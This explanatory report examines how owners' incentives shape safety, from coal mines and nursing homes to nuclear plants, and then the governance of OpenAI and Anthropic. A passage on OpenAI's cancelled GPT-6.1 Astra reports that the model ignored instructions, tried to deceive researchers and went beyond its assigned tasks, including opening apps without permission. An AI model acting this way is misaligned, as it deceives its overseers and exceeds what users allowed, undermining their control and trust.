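Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied the opposite change. Using nearly four decades of records from 4,257 American coal mines, they compared the same mines before and after a listed company bought them or their owner went public. Violations that inspectors judged unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, but those judged most likely to cause one showed no such increase. Deaths rose about fourfold relative to the sample average. Output per hour of work rose by 13%, and the extra violations came mainly from the mines where productivity rose most.

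The changes occurred only in years when coal prices were falling, and only at mines near the company's headquarters. When prices fall, shareholders find it hard to tell whether managers or the market caused low profits, so managers have more reason to make results look better. Private owners may have known the miners who worked near headquarters and cared about them. When the regulator moved its inspectors further away, violations rose at listed companies' mines but not at private ones.

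Buyers don't choose mines at random, and deaths are rare enough that a few accidents could change the result. But safety was not getting worse before the mines changed owners, and inspectors' moves were unrelated to any particular mine.

Publicity may help counter the pressure. Gilje and Wittry cite work by Christensen and colleagues on a law that made listed companies include mine safety records in their financial reports. Safety improved and productivity fell, even though the records were already public elsewhere.

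### When private equity buys a nursing home

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found that private equity ownership of American nursing homes raised the death rate of short-stay Medicare patients by 11%, counting deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it. The data cover 4.2 million of these patients between 2000 and 2017, and 1,674 homes that private equity funds bought.

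A simple before-and-after comparison shows an increase of only about 2%, because the homes took in healthier patients after a buyout. Suppose 15% of a home's patients used to die, and its new patients would have a 13.5% risk of dying under the old standard of care. If worse care raises that risk by 11%, about 15% still die, and the home appears no more dangerous than before.

To remove this distortion, Gupta and colleagues relied on patients' tendency to choose a home close to where they live. They compared patients who lived nearer to a private equity home with patients who lived nearer to a home that private equity didn't own. The two groups had similar health risks as far as the data could show, so a difference in their death rates points to the care they received. The estimate applies most directly to patients who choose by distance, although a further calculation gave a similar average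 for all the Medicare patients in the study.

After a buyout, nursing assistants spent 3% less time on each patient. These assistants provide most of the daily care, such as washing patients and helping them move. The homes employed more registered nurses, whose work is the most medical, and the sickest patients seem to have fared no worse. The deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients, who may have depended more on the assistants.

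The study can't fully account for how funds choose which homes to buy, and other research is less clear. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little decline in quality, though it did not examine deaths. Another study found that private equity raised staffing where nursing homes faced strong competition but lowered it where competition was weak.

### Why the same kind of owner had opposite effects

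When a machine injures a factory worker, the worker and their coworkers know about it. The company loses working time, pays more for insurance and may have to offer higher wages. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. A fund can therefore gain financially by preventing injuries at a company it owns.

Poor care in a nursing home is harder to notice. Many patients are frail or confused, and a family can't easily tell whether better care would have prevented a death. The government provides about 75% of an average home's revenue, and patients respond weakly, if at all, to homes' quality ratings. The decline in quality came from homes that relied more than most on Medicare, where a fund could reduce daily care without losing much income.

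Restaurants fit the same explanation, since diners can go elsewhere and inspectors visit the kitchen. Cohn and colleagues cite research by Bernstein and Sheen showing that restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity buyouts.

Debt added to the pressure in both industries. Nursing homes' interest payments rose by more than 200% after a buyout, and quality fell most at homes with larger debts and other liabilities. In factories, debt reduced the improvement but did not eliminate it.

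Part of the contrast between factories and nursing homes may also come from who owned them before the funds did, rather than from the industries themselves. The factories that became safer had belonged to listed companies, and had perhaps been under pressure over quarterly earnings. Many nursing homes had independent private owners, so a buyout may have increased the pressure for profit.

### Nuclear plants sold to profit-seeking owners

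Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profits, and critics feared they would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. The safety estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

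Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the emergency shutdowns and corrected what they regarded as errors in the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once 2008 and 2009 were excluded. It is therefore doubtful that the sales made plants safer, but neither study found that the sales made them more dangerous.

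Hausman attributes the result to the cost of shutting down a reactor. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a large profit every day it stands idle. A malfunction can shut it down, and so can the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every plant. Utilities had less to lose because their regulated prices would cover much of the cost of a shutdown.

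Hausman warns that this depends on a strict regulator. An owner's losses in a disaster are limited, so profit alone would not make it careful enough. The incentive could also disappear at a plant that is about to close, because repairs would protect no future profits.

### What decides the direction

The effect of a new owner on safety depended on what accidents cost that owner and who was watching.

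| Change of owner | Who notices poor safety | What it costs the owner | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private equity buys a listed manufacturer or similar company | Workers and inspectors | Lost work, insurance, wages and fines | Injuries fell 11–15% |
| Private equity buys a nursing home | Often nobody | Little lost revenue | Deaths rose 11% |
| Listed company takes over a coal mine | Miners and inspectors, but rarely shareholders | Little, unless an unlikely accident happens | Violations with a low accident risk rose 57% |
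| Power company buys a nuclear plant | Resident inspectors | Profits lost while the reactor is shut | No measured loss of safety |

These four industries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can suggest causes but not prove them. Mine inspectors, for example, can also order miners out of a dangerous area, yet safety still got worse under publicly listed owners, and violations rose further when the inspectors had a longer drive. The power to stop operations probably deters little unless someone is near enough to use it.

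A shortage of cash makes these problems worse, as the studies of factories and small airlines show. But money helps only if the owner has a reason to spend it on safety. The nursing homes' new owners had the money for more registered nurses, but they cut the nursing assistants' hours.

Owners also take more care over safety when it helps production. Good maintenance keeps a reactor running, so the power companies could increase output without having more accidents. In the coal mines, managers seem to have increased output by reducing safety. AI developers face both situations. Protecting a model from sabotage helps keep it in service, but delaying a release for more testing means losing revenue. The delay is especially costly for a developer that owes fixed payments for computing power.

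Like factory workers, an AI developer's customers notice many faults and can make them costly for the company. Harm to outsiders is more like poor care in a nursing home, because it may cost the developer little revenue. AI developers also face a weaker threat of a shutdown than nuclear plants do, because they lack the permanent on-site inspectors that nuclear plants have.

### Frequent accidents and rare disasters

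Most of these studies count events that happen often enough to measure. If each of 50 reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, there would be a 95% chance of no disasters in ten years. If new owners doubled the risk, that chance would still be 90%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled, so researchers have to assume that the number of small malfunctions rises and falls with the risk of a disaster.

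That assumption is reasonable when both have the same causes. Rose combined fatal and non-fatal airline accidents because pilot error or poor maintenance can lead to either. Higher profits were also associated with fewer fatal accidents. But the assumption can mislead, as it would have in the coal mines, where managers under pressure took more of the risks that were unlikely to end in an accident. Someone who looked only at the most obvious hazards would have missed the change.

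The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. According to Cohn and colleagues, investigators found that managers, under pressure to cut costs, had removed a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years. BP was highly profitable at the time. An independent panel later concluded that the company had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for a sign that its refineries were safe. Rules about ladders and gloves can lower injury rates without preventing explosions.

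A developer could make the same mistake with AI. Fewer wrong answers and customer complaints would show that it had fixed everyday faults, but a dangerous model could still be just as likely to be stolen.

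## OpenAI: from capped profit to public benefit corporation

The companies that bought mines and nursing homes could keep all their profit. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, tried to weaken the profit motive by limiting what its investors could earn and putting a nonprofit in charge of the business. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded it as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

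### The 2019 structure

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations could not pay for the computing power and staff they needed. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise billions of dollars from investors and let employees share in its profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose operating agreement made its duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*).

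Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at any one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payments to investors.

The first investors, including the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected the multiples to fall in later rounds as it made progress. Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019).

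*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects public statements about the caps, notes that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits". It also cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found that the size of the cap was not transparent.

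### How a cap changes a gamble

An investor with a cap receives the actual return or the cap, whichever is smaller. Suppose OpenAI can choose a safe plan that returns 50 times the investors' money for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times and a 90% chance of returning nothing. Without a cap, the gamble returns 100 times their money on average, so investors who care only about the average prefer it. If returns are capped at 100 times, the gamble returns 10% of 100, or 10 times, on average, and they prefer the safe plan.

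| Plan | Average return without a cap | Average return with a 100-times cap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times for certain | 50 | 50 |
| 10% chance of 1,000 times | 100 | 10 |
| 60% chance of 90 times | 54 | 54 |

The cap makes no difference to the gamble in the last row, because its best result is below 100 times the investment. Investors still prefer it to the safe plan, even though it has a 40% chance of losing everything.

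Lower profit caps discourage gambles with less extreme payoffs. Without a cap, a 60% chance of a 15-fold return is worth 9 times the investment on average, which beats a certain 8-fold return. With a 10-fold cap, the gamble is worth only 6 times the investment, less than the certain return. The caps that OpenAI negotiated after the first round may therefore have mattered more than the well-known 100-fold cap.

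Returns above the cap go to the nonprofit. If investors own everything below the cap, the gamble on 1,000 times gives the nonprofit an average of 90 times the original investment, while the safe plan gives it nothing. Capped investors resemble lenders, and the nonprofit resembles a shareholder, who collects whatever is left after lenders are paid. A nonprofit board that cared only about its income would choose the gamble. The cap therefore restrains risk only if the people who control the company prioritize the mission over financial returns.

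A cap can also make investors less patient. At a discount rate of 10%, a return of 100 times the investment in ten years is worth 38.6 times the investment today. If OpenAI delays its products by two years for safety, that falls to 31.9 times. The company might be worth more after the delay, but investors who have reached their cap would get none of the increase. A cap that rose by 20% a year would reward them for waiting, but after ten years it would have risen from 100 times to 620 times, too high to discourage many gambles.

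A cap also doesn't make investors pay for harm to the public. If a plan would return 50 times their money but endanger the public, a 100-times cap doesn't weaken their incentive to support it.

### The board dismisses Altman

The structure faced its first serious test on November 17, 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The four directors who made the decision said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to remove him and no duty to maximise investors' returns.

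Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. They were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86bn. Investors also pressed for his return. Within five days the directors had agreed to take him back, and only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat on the board.

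The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The dispute does not seem to have been about delaying a particular model. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the loss of trust was partly about safety.

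The episode is therefore strong evidence that the board's control was limited, though only weak evidence of how it would have handled a dangerous model. The directors could appoint whomever they liked, but they could not make employees stay, and much of OpenAI's value could have moved to Microsoft within weeks. Novo Nordisk, by contrast, would still have its factories and patents if its foundation replaced the managers. Altman's removal and return set off the effort to restructure OpenAI, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

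### The pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team and set a four-year deadline. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. Developers rarely put a figure on their safety investment in advance, so this promise is unusually easy to check.

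The pledge was smaller than it sounded because the 20% applied only to computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 units over the next four years, the team would be entitled to 20 units, or 2% of the total used. OpenAI also did not say whether the team would receive equal amounts each year or most of it at the end.

In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team's computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sutskever also left. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year programme and said that other research groups would continue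 its work.

The evidence suggests that, while the team existed, it did not get the computing power OpenAI had promised. Leike made the complaint under his own name, it matched what Kahn's sources described, and OpenAI did not answer it with figures. However, people who leave after a dispute may give a one-sided account, and safety work in other groups also used computing power. OpenAI could have made up the difference by 2027, but it had disbanded the team.

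OpenAI had profit caps and a controlling nonprofit throughout this period, but neither secured the team's budget. No outsider could enforce the public pledge, which OpenAI made while ChatGPT's rapid growth was creating heavy demand for the same chips.

### Investors demand a change

Caps that seemed generous in 2019 became a problem as OpenAI grew. An investor who bought in when the company was worth $3bn would reach a 100-times return once it was worth $300bn, or somewhat later if OpenAI had issued new shares. New investors faced lower caps. Suppose one of them believed that OpenAI had a 10% chance of returning 50 times their money and would otherwise return nothing. The investment would return five times their money on average without a cap, but would only break even with a 10-times cap.

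Investors made some of their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure. Those who put in $6.6bn in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In spring 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40bn investment at a valuation of $300bn, but the amount could fall to $20bn if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would not control. The nonprofit would have received shares and spent its money on health, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and academics, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Both officials supervise charities, and Delaware's also represents the charities' beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. After talks with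 both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

### Who holds what

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130bn. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Investors' returns are no longer capped.

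Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares OpenAI's new structure with the old one and with the original proposal. The table gives its main findings.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety decisions |
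| What does the nonprofit own? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Shares reportedly worth $30bn | 26%, worth $130bn, plus a warrant |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |

The nonprofit's share rose from 2% to 26%, but in return it gave up its right to profits above the caps. If OpenAI became as valuable as its founders hoped, those profits could have been worth far more than a quarter of the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair because OpenAI has not published the caps.

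The warrant will give the Foundation additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain warns that this could give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would better serve the public. The effect should be small at first. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year, and if the price did not change in the first year, the required rate would rise to only 17.9%. But if the price were just short of the target in the fourteenth year, the Foundation could lose the whole warrant by delaying an important model.

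The Foundation would lose money from a delay even without the warrant. If postponing a model lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation's original stake would fall by $6.5bn, about a quarter of the $25bn it has committed to spend on health and on protecting society from AI risks.

### The terms on safety

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the commitments would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety (Fortune, 2025).

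Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. A PBC board's usual duty to balance interests applies to their other decisions, including some that could affect safety indirectly, such as lobbying on AI laws.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes or halt a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Altman led an earlier version of the committee until September 2024 (Fortune, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, 2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since then. According to UNB, a news agency, the four-member committee deals with risks ranging from weapons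 of mass destruction to chatbots' effects on users' mental health.

Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors, plus any additional safety information. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, including Kolter.

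When the restructuring took effect, all the other directors served on both boards, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors means little if those directors also run the Foundation. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to impose its judgment in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but it had to back down.

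Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but other shareholders can help remove them. Removal takes two-thirds of shareholders' votes, and the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's holding to 20%, the required support would fall to 83%. Because the Foundation would still appoint any replacements, this power is more useful for putting pressure on directors than for taking control.

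The Foundation can also give up its special voting shares if its board wishes. It must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. That leaves time to investigate the deal, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, needs the Danish authorities' consent to give up control.

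The committee's exact powers are harder to judge because they depend partly on an unpublished document from September 2024. Not For Private Gain warned that part-time directors could not oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts.

The restructuring narrowed the nonprofit's authority but made some of OpenAI's promises easier to enforce. The old board could in principle intervene in any business decision, while the Foundation has direct authority mainly over safety and the choice of directors. But the attorneys general now have a signed agreement, the right to regular meetings and, in California, a court that can settle disputes. Employees, whose threat to leave made the 2023 board back down, cannot remove a state attorney general.

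Enforcement still depends on officials who have many other duties. Frazier doubts that the states have the resources or political will to supervise AI developers, and proposes a federal charter under which a single national authority would approve their structures and monitor them. By contrast, Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general may watch OpenAI more closely than before, because regular meetings and specific commitments have replaced a general power they could use or ignore.

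### Musk's lawsuit and the stock market listing

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded the rival developer xAI, sued to reverse the conversion and remove Altman. A federal jury found in May 2026 that he had filed the case too late, and the judge dismissed it. The dismissal removed a threat to the new structure but did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. It was then worth $852bn and still losing money, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said in April that public markets could provide much more money than private ones. But OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, that the listing might take a while because there were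 "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company."

In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. He said safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and that OpenAI had kept its complicated structure so it could make "decisions that are not obviously in the interest of our business." He said the company had discussed pausing at new levels of capability to give safety work time to catch up.

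OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. By late June it was already leaning towards a delay, partly because shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had jumped and then quickly fallen after it raised $85bn in its listing. Altman's statement is therefore weak evidence that the nonprofit structure caused the delay. It is better evidence that OpenAI could still find enough private money to choose when to list, an option that a developer short of cash might not have.

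Investors can still influence OpenAI while it is private, as SoftBank's conditions showed, but its managers don't face a share price that reacts to each quarter's results. That was the pressure that mattered in Stein's model and in the studies of factories. If OpenAI lists, the Foundation will still appoint its directors, but they will have to explain the cost of any safety delay to a much wider group of shareholders.

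### A delay and a cancelled release

In August, after its filing, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, less than a month after that announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

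OpenAI made a more costly choice on September 28, when it confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the decision to safety. The model had been due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

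Few developers have publicly cancelled a release so close to launch. But customers have good reason to avoid a model that deceives users and opens apps without permission, so an ordinary company might have made the same decision. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, which limited the revenue it gave up.

Both reports describe the cancellation as OpenAI's decision, and neither attributes it to the Foundation's committee. The committee may still have influenced it, since managers have less reason to push for a release they expect the committee to block. Its record is hard to assess from outside. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell The Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The best test of the committee's power would be a model that Altman and the investors wanted to release and that was safe for paying customers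 but dangerous to others.

### Do caps and disinterested control work?

Supporters of such structures argue that investors push less hard for risky bets when they cannot collect the largest gains, and that directors without a financial stake can refuse profitable but dangerous plans. Frazier adds that the 2019 terms seemed designed to attract investors who shared OpenAI's long-term aims. OpenAI's first backers included the charitable foundation of the technology investor Reid Hoffman.

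In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss argues that these effects are largely overstated. A cap limits what an investor earns from its stake, but not what it earns by doing business with the company. For example, if a cloud provider invests $1bn with returns capped at 10 times, its stake can return at most $10bn. If the developer later buys $100bn of computing from the provider at a 20% profit margin, the provider earns another $20bn outside the cap. A large technology company may also invest mainly to get early access to new models or to keep them from a rival, and a profit cap has little effect on either aim.

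Weiss also argues on the ECGI blog that capped owners have less reason to support safety work that pays off slowly. Suppose an early investor is on course to earn 120 times the original investment, but the return is capped at 100 times. A programme that made customers trust OpenAI more and raised the uncapped return to 150 times would be worth nothing to that investor. But if the company had a 10% chance of collapsing after an accident, a programme that removed this risk would be worth 10 times the original investment. Weiss's objection is therefore stronger for safety work that makes a company more valuable than for work that prevents its collapse.

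Finally, Weiss argues that these structures drive away money and talent. Limits on employees' earnings make it harder to hire, and founders may put in less effort if outsiders can dismiss them. OpenAI's history only partly supports this. It raised more than $10bn from Microsoft and hired many leading researchers under the old structure, but investors began to insist on a change when it needed tens of billions. Weiss expects less famous start-ups to have more trouble, and warns that two companies are too few to support general conclusions.

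Whether a loss of capital harms the public depends on what the money would have paid for. Weiss assumes that society loses safe and ethical innovation when investors stay away, but a shortage of money can also lower risk by slowing a developer down. OpenAI had several well-funded rivals, though, so keeping the caps would probably have slowed the company much more than the field as a whole.

Growth had made the original 100-times cap largely irrelevant to new investors. Someone who bought shares when OpenAI was worth $852bn would reach that cap only if the company's value rose to about $85 trillion, which is most of the world's annual economic output. A 10-times cap would still matter, because it would take effect at $8.5 trillion. For new investors, the restructuring mainly removed the prospect of a low cap. Such a cap would have discouraged more gambles than the original one, but it would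 also have made it harder to raise money.

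## Anthropic: a trust, founder control and a stock market listing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in 2021. It never had a nonprofit parent or a limit on what its investors could earn, and has instead tried to protect its safety decisions by dividing up the votes. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors, while the founders have a majority of the votes on other matters. In November 2026 Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing on record. Eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced that it had delayed training its next model for safety reasons.

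### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
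| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders can vote, but the founders can outvote all of them combined. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company but have no general vote.

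The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

Class F protects the founders more fully than ordinary dual-class shares would, because its 50.1% of the votes doesn't depend on how many shares they own, so they can give shares away and keep their majority. The seven founders each have about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. If they had ordinary founders' shares with ten votes each, they would have 53% of the votes before the gifts. Afterward, they would own 2% of the company and have only 17% of the votes.

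This also means the founders bear little of the cost of their decisions. If a safety delay took $10bn off the value of the company, the seven of them would lose about $1bn now, or $200m after giving away most of their shares, and other shareholders would lose the rest. Jensen and Meckling argued that managers with a small stake spend more of the company's money on their own aims. The founders' aims may include safety, but they could just as well include being first to build a very powerful model, and the shareholders can't vote down either aim.

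A majority of the founders still in the group (four, if all seven remain) must agree on how to cast the Class F vote. If they can't, the vote follows the split among Class A shareholders, so the public has the most influence when the founders are divided.

Founder control ends once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so an activist fund like the one that challenged DuPont could contest only about a third of the seats each year. The fund could not win a majority even after several years, because the trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

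### The trust's majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors but has no vote on other shareholder matters. Since a company's board appoints its chief executive, the trust could in principle bring about the removal of Dario Amodei, who is also a co-founder.

The trust can choose a majority of the board, but *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of its four seats has an additional approval requirement, so it can fill only three of the seven entirely by itself. The trust has also left a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a guide to the arrangements before the listing, counted three directors chosen by the trust in early October and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

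Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. They choose new trustees by majority vote but must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which Nasdaq's usual rules would reserve for independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes law professor Kevin Frazier calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

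When the prospectus appeared, four of the five trustee positions were filled. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. According to the prospectus, the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four built a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Roche and the Novo Nordisk Foundation could judge the drug research they funded, but the trustees would have to rely more on Anthropic's staff, or on the directors they appoint, to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

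Accounts differ on whether the trust can block particular decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

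Anthropic's safety policy explains part of the difference. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic prepares a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on whether the assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

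This is a useful check, because a company in a race can always say that a rival will do the same anyway. But the policy does not require the trust's approval if Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer conclude that a model is safe in its own right. OpenAI's safety committee, by comparison, can halt any release. Frazier found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that expressly requires management to defer to the board on a release.

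### How to overrule the trust

When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The details were in a private agreement. The charter that loops examined had no such provision. It allowed Anthropic to convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed and several classes of shareholders approved by large majorities.

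On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That gives employees a formal role in disputes like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when staff got Altman back by threatening to leave. If directors chosen by Anthropic's trust dismissed Amodei, his fellow founders could try to win the employees' votes, and nobody would have to resign.

The employees could also protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders. Many own shares and would lose money if a long delay hurt the company, but some joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. If the most worried employees leave, the votes pass to those who remain. Evidence from other newly listed companies suggests that a listing makes employees more likely to leave.

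### Who can enforce the duties

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people the company affects and with its public benefit. Anthropic's prospectus describes that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. Only shareholders can sue if the directors fail to strike this balance.

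The listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue. Before it, they needed to own 2% of the company between them, which would be worth $30bn at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. Shareholders of a listed PBC need only $2m of shares, or about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's listing price. A small pension fund that thought Anthropic was neglecting safety could now go to court, and so could a hedge fund that thought it was neglecting profit. Neither would be likely to win, because PBC directors have so much discretion.

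The agreement that governs the trust is much harder for outsiders to enforce. According to Sharma, they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing and keep that stake until the case ends. That total excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own, but a 10% stake would still cost tens of billions of dollars. Nobody who bought all their shares in the listing could qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' group have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but if they all ignored one of its terms, ordinary shareholders could do little.

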